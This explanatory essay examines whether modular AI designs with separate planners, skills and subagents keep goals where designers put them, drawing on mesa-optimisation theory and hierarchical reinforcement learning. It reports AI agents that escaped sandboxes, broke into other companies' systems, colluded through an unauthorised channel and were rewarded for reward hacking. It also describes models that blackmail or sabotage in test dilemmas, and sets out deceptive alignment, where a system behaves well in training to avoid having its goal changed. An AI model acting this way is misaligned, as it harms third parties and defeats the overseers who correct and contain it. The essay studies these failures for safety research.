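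Drexler's services are meant to avoid these problems by having no single agent with a lasting goal. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that people will find such an arrangement hard to maintain. Here, a tool AI only answers questions or makes predictions, and people decide what to do with the results, while an agent AI acts by itself.

Branwen's first argument is that competition favours agents economically, because a person who has to approve every trade or move slows the system down, and a competitor can gain an advantage by removing that person. The second argument is that agents will be better at answering questions. A system can draw better conclusions if it chooses which data to learn from, which experiments to run, how long to think and when to consult a database. These choices are actions, so the methods that teach an agent to act well in the world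 can also teach it to make them well. Developers who only want a better tool may therefore end up training an agent.

Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions partly answers the first argument. His bounded tasks offer an answer to the second, because a research service, for instance, may decide which page to open next without having a goal that outlasts its report. The remaining disagreement is about whether a system trained to search, use tools and persist through difficulties will apply those habits only within the limits of its task.

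Developers have largely moved towards agents, as Branwen expected. Widely used coding tools now work as agents, and OpenAI describes the ability to work persistently for long periods as crucial for solving complex tasks. By contrast, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, is trying to develop AI that isn't an agent. Fortune (2026) reports that his organisation, LawZero, is researching a "Scientist AI" whose main purpose is to understand the world and not to act in it. Bengio says he is now very confident that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. Even if he is right, Branwen's economic argument would still apply, because people would have to choose such a system over a rival that could also act for them.

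### When the modules train together

The proposals to keep autonomy at the top assume that the goal stays in the part where the designers put it, but training can spread it to other parts. Engineers often train several modules together because this tends to improve performance. They measure the error in the final result and adjust every module to reduce it, including modules that were only supposed to describe the world.

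Suppose engineers train a tea-carrying robot in this way, in homes without children. Its world model may learn to divide the floor into "clear" and "blocked", because nothing else affects whether the tea arrives. When a toddler appears, the model represents the child the same way as a footstool. A guardrail that adds a cost for passing close to a child cannot work, because the description it receives contains no child. The engineers wrote their concern for children into the cost module, but the world model learned which differences to represent without any such instruction.

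The parts that propose actions can also pick up goals. If engineers add a guardrail after LeCun's policy module has learned a skill, the module will keep proposing the old plans until it has trained on new ones.

LeCun's design reduces the first of these problems, because its world model learns mainly by predicting its observations rather than by earning rewards. But the fixed intrinsic cost can still go wrong, as Byrnes noticed while replying to a reader, because the modules that supply its input keep learning. If the 40th number in the description stands for the distance to the nearest person, the cost function can penalise low values. After more training, the same number might stand for the brightness of the room, and the unchanged function would then make the robot avoid the dark.

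Engineers can reduce this risk by freezing the perception module as well, or by checking the cost function after each round of training. But freezing perception would prevent the robot from learning to recognise anything new.

One of Byrnes's readers expected the actor and the critic each to develop some knowledge of the world and some ability to plan, and recommended ignoring the modules' labels and looking at the details of architecture and training instead. Byrnes thought the labels were still useful. Even if a world model and a critic each consist of a trillion uninterpretable numbers, engineers know where each set is stored, what it is for and how training updates it, and this affects how they might intervene. He also thought that a world model in this kind of system was unlikely to secretly contain a complete planner. His main worry was that the system could produce a disastrous plan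 even if every module did its proper job.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had the bounded task of attacking a particular program and retrieving a hidden answer called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to their tasks. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

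OpenAI's explanation begins with reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. Its investigators found that similar behaviour had earned rewards during training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. Attempts to explore systems outside the limits of the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

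The second part of the explanation is that the agents rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through an unauthorised channel. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join these discussions.

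Drexler's argument for bounded tasks assumes that the tasks end, but a task that ends only with success has no natural end if success is impossible. Some agents continued after they had found the right flag because they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so days of further intrusion did not raise their scores.

Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began to acquire access and information that might be useful to the group. OpenAI describes these as instrumentally useful capabilities, and the behaviour resembles what instrumental convergence predicts. But other agents read the same messages, concluded that the activity was unethical and refused to take part.

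LeCun blames the incident on leaky sandboxes. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that better oversight and system design would have prevented it. His own safety plans rely on sandboxes. In 2023, he dismissed the idea of AI escaping human control partly because he trusted people to test powerful systems thoroughly in sandboxes first (Fortune, 2023). His plan to develop cost functions by trial and error is also safe only if the sandboxes do not leak.

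LeCun is right that a secret ambition isn't needed to explain why the agents looked for flags. But OpenAI had asked them to exploit the weakness in a particular program, not to steal the answer from another company. At least one agent noted in its written reasoning that its actions were arguably unauthorised. The incident involved a specification gap, because the grader accepted a flag however the agent had obtained it, and a training gap, because earlier rewards had taught the model to look for ways round its limits. A stronger sandbox would not have closed either gap. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

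The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had turned off some of its normal safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It calls the combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents an "outlier scenario". In a test OpenAI created afterwards, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they ran with the instructions and control software from its products.

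The incident is evidence about what language-model agents may do with goals that people assign them. It does not test a planner that directs separately trained modules, and the agents had no planner above them with a written cost function or guardrails. It is more direct evidence about Drexler's services, but still incomplete. The tasks were bounded, as he recommends, but the limits on resources and communication that he also recommends were loose or failed.

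### What confinement does achieve

Confinement can still make runaway optimisation less likely and limit the damage it does. A household robot with no network connection cannot copy its software to another computer, even if that plan scores well on its cost function. An agent that must stop after an hour has less time to find a way round its limits than one that can work for a week. OpenAI found that longer reasoning was associated with more participation in the unauthorised activity, which suggests that such limits matter in practice.

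A single barrier is not enough to contain a capable agent that may look for weaknesses in it. OpenAI now plans its research systems assuming that agents may break through any one control, and it puts several independent controls around the riskiest work. It is also changing its rewards so that agents score well for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This gives agents an acceptable way to end an impossible task, which confinement alone cannot do.

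Keeping the goal in a separate module is similarly useful in practice, because people know where to find it. If the robot in Byrnes's example begins to bargain for access to its charger, its engineers can look for the term responsible and remove it. But they would have to notice the bargaining first, and the robot could persuade its owner in an ordinary conversation, without breaking through any barrier.

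## How can a trained part come to pursue a different goal?

In training, a part may learn a goal that differs from the one the planner gives it. Engineers can't fix this by deleting a bad term, as they could in a written cost function. Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why an agent might end up with parts that work against each other: subgoals, pointers and search.

### Subgoals, pointers and search

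A subgoal causes trouble when it leaves out something the whole task requires. For example, a part's subgoal may cover building stairs but not leaving room for a bedroom. Designers can't simply avoid subgoals, because splitting up a task may be the only efficient way to do it.

A pointer links the part's narrow goal to the system's overall goal. An agent that builds a more capable successor could let the successor learn everything the agent values, but this makes no sense for a part, which is useful only if its problem is smaller than the whole. The planner therefore has to reward the part based on an estimate of its performance, and that estimate can be high even when the work is bad. For example, if a house-building planner rewards its plumbing part whenever the pressure gauge reads normal, the part can earn the same reward by jamming the gauge as by fixing the leak. Demski and Garrabrant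 leave open how a planner could ask only for the repair.

Designers sometimes find a part by trial and error, as in machine learning. If the problem is rich enough, this outer search may select a mesa-optimiser, a program that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. That goal must have helped in the cases the outer search checked, or the program would not have been selected. It must also be easier to pursue than the original goal, or the program would only repeat the outer search. For example, a search for a good pizza-maker might produce a program that aims at kneading dough and chopping ingredients. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent should not count on outsmarting its own parts without a strong account of why it always could.

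### When training produces a searcher

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave this problem its standard vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer, rather than the cap itself, did the searching.

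"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training algorithm the base optimiser and the measure it optimises the base objective. A mesa-optimiser's own target is the mesa-objective. The paper compares training to evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes but has produced people who care about food, friends and comfort, and who sometimes decide not to have children.

Two lines of mathematics show where the objectives can come apart:

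θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the system's internal numbers, π for a policy and E for an average over the training cases. The first line describes training, which chooses the numbers whose policy does best on the base objective. The second describes a mesa-optimiser, which chooses the policy that does best on its own objective, O_mesa. Training scores only the policy, so O_mesa does not appear in the first line, and training can produce any mesa-objective that leads to a high-scoring policy.

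Training does not always produce a searcher. A few fixed rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so a system that learns the game has no need to search. Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour search, and they support this with a simple model. Suppose training has P bits of optimisation power, where each bit halves the range of candidates that remain. Finding a system that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of them. Training divides the rest among N kinds of situation that each need different behaviour, so the total effort applied to each situation is

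(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training has P = 1,000 bits of optimization to divide equally among the kinds of situation, and finding a searcher that adds x = 10 bits in any situation uses 300 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, each gets 100 bits without a searcher and 70 + 10 = 80 with one. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 bits without a searcher and 7 + 10 = 17 with one. Training with a searcher does better whenever there are more than 30 kinds of situation, because the searcher's 10 bits apply in full to each one, while the bits from training are divided among them.

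Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and say that researchers understand the real conditions very poorly. They also expect search to be more likely in large networks, in systems with memory, and where training favours short programs. For example, a general method for solving mazes may be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, so training might find the general method even if it uses only that maze. Tasks that involve predicting people may also make search more likely, because people plan, and a system that can represent planning may be able to use the same mechanism for its own planning.

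Modular designs work against mesa-optimisers through narrow tasks and handwritten search. Hubinger and colleagues cite Drexler's services as an example of narrow tasks. LeCun's actor already searches for plans, so learning to search would improve the trained modules around it less. But a trained estimate of the objective can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations, and the handwritten search will then look for plans that score well on the wrong estimate. A language-model subagent has neither protection, because it is a large network trained on a huge variety of tasks and a great deal of human writing. By these criteria, it is much more likely to be a mesa-optimiser than a skill for gripping cups is.

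### Two goals that agree in training

Suppose a planner needs a part that can take a robot to the door of any room. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training such a part in mazes where every door is red, with a base objective that rewards reaching a door. If nothing else in the mazes is red, a part that aims for doors and a part that aims for red things will earn the same score, however many of these mazes are used.

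The robot then works in a building with blue doors and red fire extinguishers. The planner sets reaching the door as the subgoal, but a part that learned to aim for red things steers round the furniture to an extinguisher. The subgoal and its reward were both correct. Hubinger and colleagues call a part like this pseudo-aligned, because its objective matches the intended one on past training data but not in every situation it may meet. Many researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system keeps its abilities in new conditions but does not pursue the intended goal.

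Putting blue doors in a few of the training mazes would expose this mistake. Another of their examples is harder to fix. In a training room, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. The training data show that the light is what matters, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. But a part whose goal is light and a part whose goal is pressing buttons will both press as often as they can, and training can't favour one over the other because it selects for behaviour.

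Training may even favour the wrong goal if pursuing it takes less computation. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces the chance of reproducing twenty years later. A dislike of pain gets nearly the same result with far less thought. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect many systems to become good at pursuing proxies first and aligned only later, if at all.

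They describe several ways for a part to be pseudo-aligned, mostly with cleaning robots:

- Side-effect alignment: the robot aims to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible, which cleans them. If it gets the chance, it scatters the dust and sweeps again.
- Instrumental alignment: the robot aims to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, and cleaning floors is the easiest way to do so until it finds a potted plant full of soil.
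- Approximate alignment: the network cannot represent the base objective exactly, so it pursues something close to it.
- Suboptimality alignment: the robot aims to reduce the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it picks up is destroyed. It cleans well because of the mistake.

Modular systems are appealing partly because engineers can improve one module without touching the others, but suboptimality alignment complicates such improvements. A more accurate world model, for example, would correct this robot's mistake about dirt, and the robot would then have no reason to clean.

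### Deceptive alignment

A part with the wrong goal might behave well in training because it predicts that training would otherwise change its goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It is an adversarial case of Goodhart's law.

Their illustration is a robot on a three-by-three grid that runs the same task five times. The base objective is to reach corner A, while the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many of the five runs as possible. The first two runs are training. If the robot goes to B in either of them, training permanently changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, training leaves its objective unchanged, and it can go to B in the remaining three runs. A robot that knows all this will go to A in training so that it can reach B three times instead of once. If only one run followed training, the robot would reach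 B once either way and have no reason to wait.

Hubinger and colleagues set three conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The system's objective must extend beyond the next change to its internal numbers. A robot that cared only about the current run would go straight to B.
2. The system must be able to model the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and must have some idea what that objective is.
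3. The system must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because it can do something to stop it.

These conditions may be possible without being likely. How likely they are depends heavily on what a part can learn about its surroundings. A gripping skill that receives only joint angles and pressure readings is unlikely to learn that engineers are training it. A language model is more likely to, because its training data may include many accounts of how companies train language models.

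More training does not reliably correct a wrong goal. As a system learns more about the base objective, training may build that objective into the system's goals, or the system may only represent it as a fact about its situation. Its behaviour in training can be the same either way. Once a deceptive system performs perfectly, training also puts little pressure on its goal to change, so the wrong goal may become fixed.

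### A different meaning of inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" for the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and "outer alignment" for the match between the base objective and what the programmers want. Byrnes (2026), in *The technical alignment problem*, applies both terms to a different, "brain-like" kind of system. People write its reward function by hand, and it works rather like the innate drives that make pain bad and food good. A learned value estimator predicts how much reward a plan will bring, and the system carries out plans that the estimator rates highly. LeCun's design is similar, with a fixed intrinsic cost and a trained critic, though its actor also uses the intrinsic cost directly.

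| | Hubinger and colleagues | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| What do people write? | The base objective and the training algorithm | The reward function and the learning algorithms |
| What might go wrong in learning? | Training produces a searcher with the wrong objective | The value estimator rates plans wrongly |
| What does inner alignment compare? | The base objective and the mesa-objective | The reward function and the estimated value of plans |
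| When does the learning happen? | Mostly before use | Throughout use |

In the first picture, engineers may not know that they have built an optimiser, and the main danger comes when training ends or conditions change. In the second, they know where the planning happens. The danger is that the value estimator must estimate the value of plans unlike any that have earned a reward before, and that its estimates keep changing while the system is in use.

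Byrnes describes several ways for the estimator to go wrong. The same punishments could teach it that lying is bad or that getting caught lying is bad, and these lead to very different plans. The system may also assign a reward to the wrong cause, as when somebody punched by one identical twin becomes nervous around the other. And a goal may lose its meaning when the world model improves. An AI system that aims to do what its owner wants might at first assume that the owner's wishes are consistent. If it later learns enough psychology to recognise that they conflict, its past rewards don't determine what the goal should mean from then on.

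A perfect estimator would not be safe either. A robot could give itself enormous rewards by hacking into its own reward system, so an estimator that predicted reward perfectly would rate that plan very highly. An estimator that rated the plan poorly would be making a mistake, and Byrnes calls this kind of mistake inner misalignment. He concludes that engineers should sometimes prevent updates that make the estimator more accurate, and should look for methods that connect the designers' intentions directly to the system's goals. Better ways of reading a network's internal workings might be one such method.

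Byrnes also rejects the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what its designers meant and do that. If aliens proved that they had created humanity and had meant people to eat their children, people would understand the intention and still refuse to adopt it.

### Does the argument apply to parts?

One reader of Demski and Garrabrant's work objected that it seems to assume parts with long-term goals. A planner could give a part a subgoal with a time limit, a restricted set of actions, or instructions to use only familiar methods. The reader gave the example of writing a blog post as a subgoal of larger aims, and trying to write it well without constantly thinking about those aims or endlessly rechecking every word.

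This is a good objection to deceptive alignment, because a part whose goal covers nothing after its current task does not meet the first of the three conditions. It is weaker against the part that goes to fire extinguishers, which can fail within a single short trip. A time limit in the subgoal also does not guarantee one in the goal the part learned. Demski and Garrabrant consider using a part that only searches through staircase designs and has no goals about stairs. They reply that a powerful enough search may still find a mesa-optimiser, and that acting as an agent would help it with almost any goal.

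Another reader argued that designers can often confine a part more easily than a complete AI system, because they control what the part's outputs can affect. This reader worked on a model that only chose which items to show a user, and thought that not much could go wrong even if a superhuman AI made the choice. The argument is plausible for many parts in ordinary software, but it is not very reassuring for a coding subagent that can run commands and browse the web.

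A further objection is that Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, warn against taking "mesa-optimiser" to mean a subsystem or subagent. They use the term for the whole trained network, not a small agent that forms inside it. In the discussion of the paper, a defender of the term said that many people rightly find such an inner agent far-fetched, since it is unclear why training would favour one. Another participant disagreed, arguing that evolution-like processes can produce agents at more than one level.

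The distinction matters less when engineers train the modules of a system separately, because each module is then a whole trained network with its own base objective, and the theory applies to it directly. If engineers train all the modules together on the final result, the theory applies to the combined system and does little to show whether the world model or any other single module has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that some of their arguments also hold when an intelligent agent deliberately creates a subagent, which is closer to what an orchestrator does.

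### Can training fix what a model pursues?

The early experiments on goal misgeneralisation, such as those with the coin and the keys, did not show that the agents were mesa-optimisers. In the coin game, an agent with a fixed habit of running right would behave the same way as one that searched for ways to reach the end of the level.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from language models. It describes attempts to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these dilemmas, a model working with tools can pursue its goal or avoid shutdown by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

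Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers in which the assistant took the same kind of action but also discussed its ethics and values, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. A larger set of such answers, around 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

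Just 3 million tokens of very different material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, produced the same improvement. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. For the final version, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

These results fit the theory that good behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals. An example of an assistant declining to blackmail someone does not show whether the assistant objects to blackmail or merely failed to notice the opportunity. Adding an explanation of why it declined rules out some of the alternatives. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct support in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They gave two models identical alignment training, but the models learned different values because they had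 earlier trained on different documents about how they should behave.

Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the improvement carried over to other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, whereas training on the advice did better on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training examples. Even a perfect score can mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8% when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

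In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of this kind of training survived later reinforcement learning. So some training affects behaviour beyond its examples, but it is hard to predict which kinds will. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's first author, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but he remains very worried about future ones.

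The experiments with Claude tested whole language models, so they are most relevant to modular systems that use them as subagents. Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour arose largely because Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests required it to use tools. A developer who turns a chat model into a subagent makes the same change from conversation to tool use. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the tests when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Orchestrators often assign their subagents new roles, which might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test this.

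Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training exercises that reward cheating, as OpenAI's research model did before the Hugging Face incident.

The results are much weaker evidence about skills, critics and other parts that learn mainly from rewards. Kutasov and colleagues could teach Claude reasons because Claude already understood English, and a gripping skill has no comparable understanding to build on. Byrnes goes further and argues that good behaviour in language models is no guide to how reinforcement learners in general will behave. On this view, language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, which makes them more likely to follow instructions in a common-sense way. A system that discovers its own ways to earn rewards lacks that advantage.

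## What goes wrong between a planner and the skills trained beneath it?

A skill can learn to achieve exactly the subgoal its planner sets and still make the whole system perform badly. The fault then lies in the delegation gap, the mismatch between the subgoal and the top-level objective. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, both are numerical rewards, so researchers can calculate how much a badly chosen subgoal reduces the top-level reward. In robotics, they can measure how well a planner and a skill work together.

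### Rewarding obedience

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) describes an early design that creates this gap on purpose. In its hierarchy, modelled on a feudal estate, managers at each level set tasks for the level below and reward or punish it, and only the lowest level acts in the world. Under a principle called reward hiding, a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out an order, whether or not this helped with the manager's own task. Under information hiding, a sub-manager cannot observe the task its manager received, and the manager can observe whether the level below carried out the order and at what cost, but not how.

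Reward hiding is useful because the top manager gives mostly bad orders early in training, before it has found the goal. If the workers earned a reward only when the whole system succeeded, they would learn almost nothing during this time. With reward hiding, a worker ordered to go east learns to go east, even if the goal is in the west.

Dayan and Hinton tested the design in a maze, which they divided into quarters, then divided each quarter again, with a manager for each region. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search within the current one. In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower than an ordinary learner at first, because it wasted many moves on orders that nobody could carry out, but later it learned much faster. The same thing happened after the researchers moved the goal. The system took a while to stop searching the old place, but it already had the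 skills to get around the rest of the maze.

The trained system also took some detours. On one square it tended to go north when south would have been better, because of how the researchers had divided the maze. A worker that knew the task one level above its manager's could sometimes avoid such a detour. But Dayan and Hinton point out that if every worker considered every task above it, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze. Demski and Garrabrant's house-builder has the same difficulty with its stairs.

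### Two doors

Later methods differ in how much of a skill the programmer writes. In the simplest version of options, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in the late 1990s, the programmer supplies the skill's complete policy and the planner learns only when to use it. In Parr and Russell's "abstract machines", the programmer specifies some of a skill's choices and leaves the rest to learning. Both methods find the best behaviour the programmer's restrictions allow, but learning cannot remove bad restrictions.

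The MAXQ method asks for less. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, has the programmer specify only when a subtask is over and how desirable each way of ending it is. The learner works out how to get there. To compare skills, it splits the value of using one into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the parent's task, s is the current state and a is a skill the parent could choose. V is the expected reward while the skill runs. C, the completion function, is the expected reward from then until the parent's task is finished.

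Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. A passenger is either in the taxi or at one of four places, and wants to go to one of those four places, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 possible states. The taxi can learn to drive to a given place without tracking the passenger, so this skill involves far fewer states. The taxi can also use the same skill to fetch the passenger and to deliver them.

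Ignoring the rest of the task can also be costly. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal outside, and each step costs 1. Its planner has a skill called "leave the room", which can use either of two doors:

| | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Right door | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The skill learns to go left because that takes 3 steps instead of 5. The robot then takes 13 steps in total when it could have taken 9, so the delegation gap adds 4 steps. Training worked correctly, since the skill found the shortest way to do what its subgoal describes.

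Dietterich calls such a solution recursively optimal, meaning that each skill is the best possible for its own subtask, given the skills it calls. A hierarchically optimal solution is the best one for the whole task that the hierarchy allows, and here it leaves by the right-hand door. In MAXQ's terms, V is −3 and C is −10, so the planner correctly predicts a total of −13. But the planner can only choose "leave the room", and the skill that chooses the door ignores C.

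Engineers can repair the skill by adding the remaining cost to each exit. Leaving by the left door then costs 3 + 10 = 13 and leaving by the right door costs 5 + 4 = 9, so the skill learns to go right. However, someone has to supply the 10 and the 4, and in MAXQ the programmer has to guess them, which Dietterich admits can be difficult. The numbers also apply to only one goal. If the robot's next goal is just outside the left door, the old numbers will send it the wrong way. The skill must then either be retrained or take the goal into account, although it was useful partly because it didn't depend on the goal.

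In *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes (2008) let the learner find these numbers itself. A parent gives its child a subsidy that depends on the state in which the child finishes, and the parent learns how much each of these states is worth to it. In one of their examples, a taxi starts in a room with a fuel pump and has to reach a goal in the next room. A recursively optimal skill leaves by the lower door without refuelling, because the penalties for running out of fuel come only in the next room, and the taxi ends with a total reward of −50. The hierarchically optimal policy refuels, leaves by the upper door and gets a total reward of 3.

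In experiments by Schultink and colleagues, subsidies led to hierarchically optimal behaviour, but they have no proof that this will always happen. To respond to a subsidy for arriving with a full tank, the skill also has to track the fuel level, which it could ignore if it only had to leave the room.

Another fix is to give the planner a separate skill for each door. Dietterich notes that the problem does not arise when a subtask can end in only one state, because the planner can then compare 13 with 9 itself. This is easy with two doors, but a robot hand can put down a cup in thousands of positions, and any of them might affect the next step. Dietterich also describes letting the planner reconsider at every step instead of waiting for the skill to finish. This often gives better results, but the system has to learn values for every state at every level, which takes more exploration, computation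 and memory.

A subtask's wording can rule out the better route. Zhang's lecture slides, *CS394R Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar room with the subtask "exit by the nearest door". A skill that follows this instruction has to go left, however much reward the planner would give for using the other exit. Going left is then also hierarchically optimal, because the hierarchy allows nothing else.

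### Bonuses that cannot change the goal

Designers often add small rewards for progress, because a learner may never reach a distant goal if it earns nothing along the way. These rewards can accidentally give the learner a different goal. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a simulated bicycle towards its destination but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each lap.

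Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the learner receives the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. If γ is 1, the bonuses along a route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because everything in between cancels out. A bicycle that rides in a circle gets nothing, since it ends where it began.

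Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this kind of bonus never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designer chooses. They also proved that any other bonus that depends only on states and actions will change the best policy in some environments. If the task ends, the guarantee requires the potential to be the same in every state where it can end, and designers normally set it to zero there.

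Potential-based bonuses that satisfy the guarantee cannot fix the two-door problem, because they leave the skill's goal unchanged and that goal is wrong. Every exit is an end for a skill, so the rule about ends applies to both doors. Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal along the best route, which is −9 at the start. If the potential is zero at both doors, the bonuses add up to 9 on either route. The skill scores −3 + 9 = 6 for going left and −5 + 9 = 4 for going right, so it still goes left. If the doors keep their true potentials of −10 and −4, the scores are −4 for left and 0 for right, and the skill goes right. But this breaks the rule about ends, and it amounts to subtracting the remaining steps from the score at each exit.

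The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, and a learner may not find that policy. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), Delgrange, Avni and colleagues gave a standard learner a potential-based bonus for approaching a target in a grid of nine rooms with moving adversaries. It learned to avoid some of the adversaries but not to reach the target.

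### When the planner and the skill do not fit

When a planner and a skill learn at the same time, each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Suppose a robot's planner sends it to the kitchen on the first day of training and the robot drives into a wall. The planner learns that sending the robot to the kitchen fails. By the tenth day the skill can find the kitchen, but the planner's records still describe the first day's skill. Meanwhile, the skill may have spent days practising subgoals that the planner no longer sends.

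Dayan and Hinton dealt with part of this problem by letting a manager learn from an order only if the levels below had carried it out, with a time limit for impossible orders. HIRO, a method that Nachum and colleagues published in 2018, replaces each old subgoal in its records with one that would make the current skill act as the earlier version did.

Many robot makers avoid the problem by training both parts separately on a fixed set of human demonstrations. The planner then gets no information about what the skill can do. Grislain, Kappel and colleagues studied this mismatch in simulated robot arms in *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026). Their planner takes an image of the scene and an English instruction, and generates a series of images of how the scene should look at later points. A controller then moves the arm to turn each scene into the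 next. The planner learned from demonstrations by people operating the arms remotely, so it may generate a scene that a person could produce but the controller can't.

The ORCHID method trains the planner and the controller on their joint attempts at tasks. The system attempts each task several times and keeps the first success. The planner then trains on the scenes that the controller actually reached, and the controller trains on the movements that worked with the planner's images. On the CALVIN benchmark, the arm receives five instructions in a row, and its score is the average number it completes before failing. Three rounds of this training raised the score from 2.69 to 4.28 and the share of runs that completed all five instructions from 29% to 71%.

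Grislain and colleagues also tested which part had needed to change. They retrained each part after one round of practice, using the same amount of data as before, and tried every combination of old and new. The average scores were:

| | Original controller | Retrained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 2.69 | 2.86 |
| Retrained planner | 2.45 | 2.89 |

As intended, retraining only the planner brought the scenes the arm reached closer to the ones the planner had specified. The average difference between the images fell from 12.30 to 11.42, but the arm completed fewer tasks. Grislain and colleagues explain that an image leaves out information that matters. For example, a grip that will hold and one that will slip may look the same. The original controller had learned its movements from images of human demonstrations, which differed from the retrained planner's images.

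Most of the improvement came from retraining the controller, and retraining the planner as well added only 0.03. But the new controller had become better at working with one particular planner, not better in general. When the researchers gave it correct subgoal images from human demonstrations, it succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the original. This specialization makes it less useful as a module that engineers can move between systems.

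ORCHID also makes little progress if the robot almost never succeeds at first, because it then has little to learn from. It scores attempts only on whether the robot completes the task, so if the first success opens a drawer in a way that would damage a real one, both parts may learn that method.

### Safe places that the skill cannot reach safely

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) examines subgoals meant to keep a robot out of danger. In its simulated mazes and arm-control task, the number of steps the robot spends in danger zones during a run should stay below a limit. The planner sets a new subgoal every few steps, and a trained network estimates how likely each possible subgoal is to be safe.

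This estimate was not enough by itself. The planner could learn to pick places that were safe but out of reach, such as a spot behind an obstacle, which forced the controller to find a long way round. Gorbov and colleagues therefore added a second estimate, Q_c, of the total cost the robot will incur if it pursues the subgoal. The planner's training includes a penalty of λ × Q_c, and the weight λ adjusts itself:

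λ ← max(0, λ + Q_c − d)

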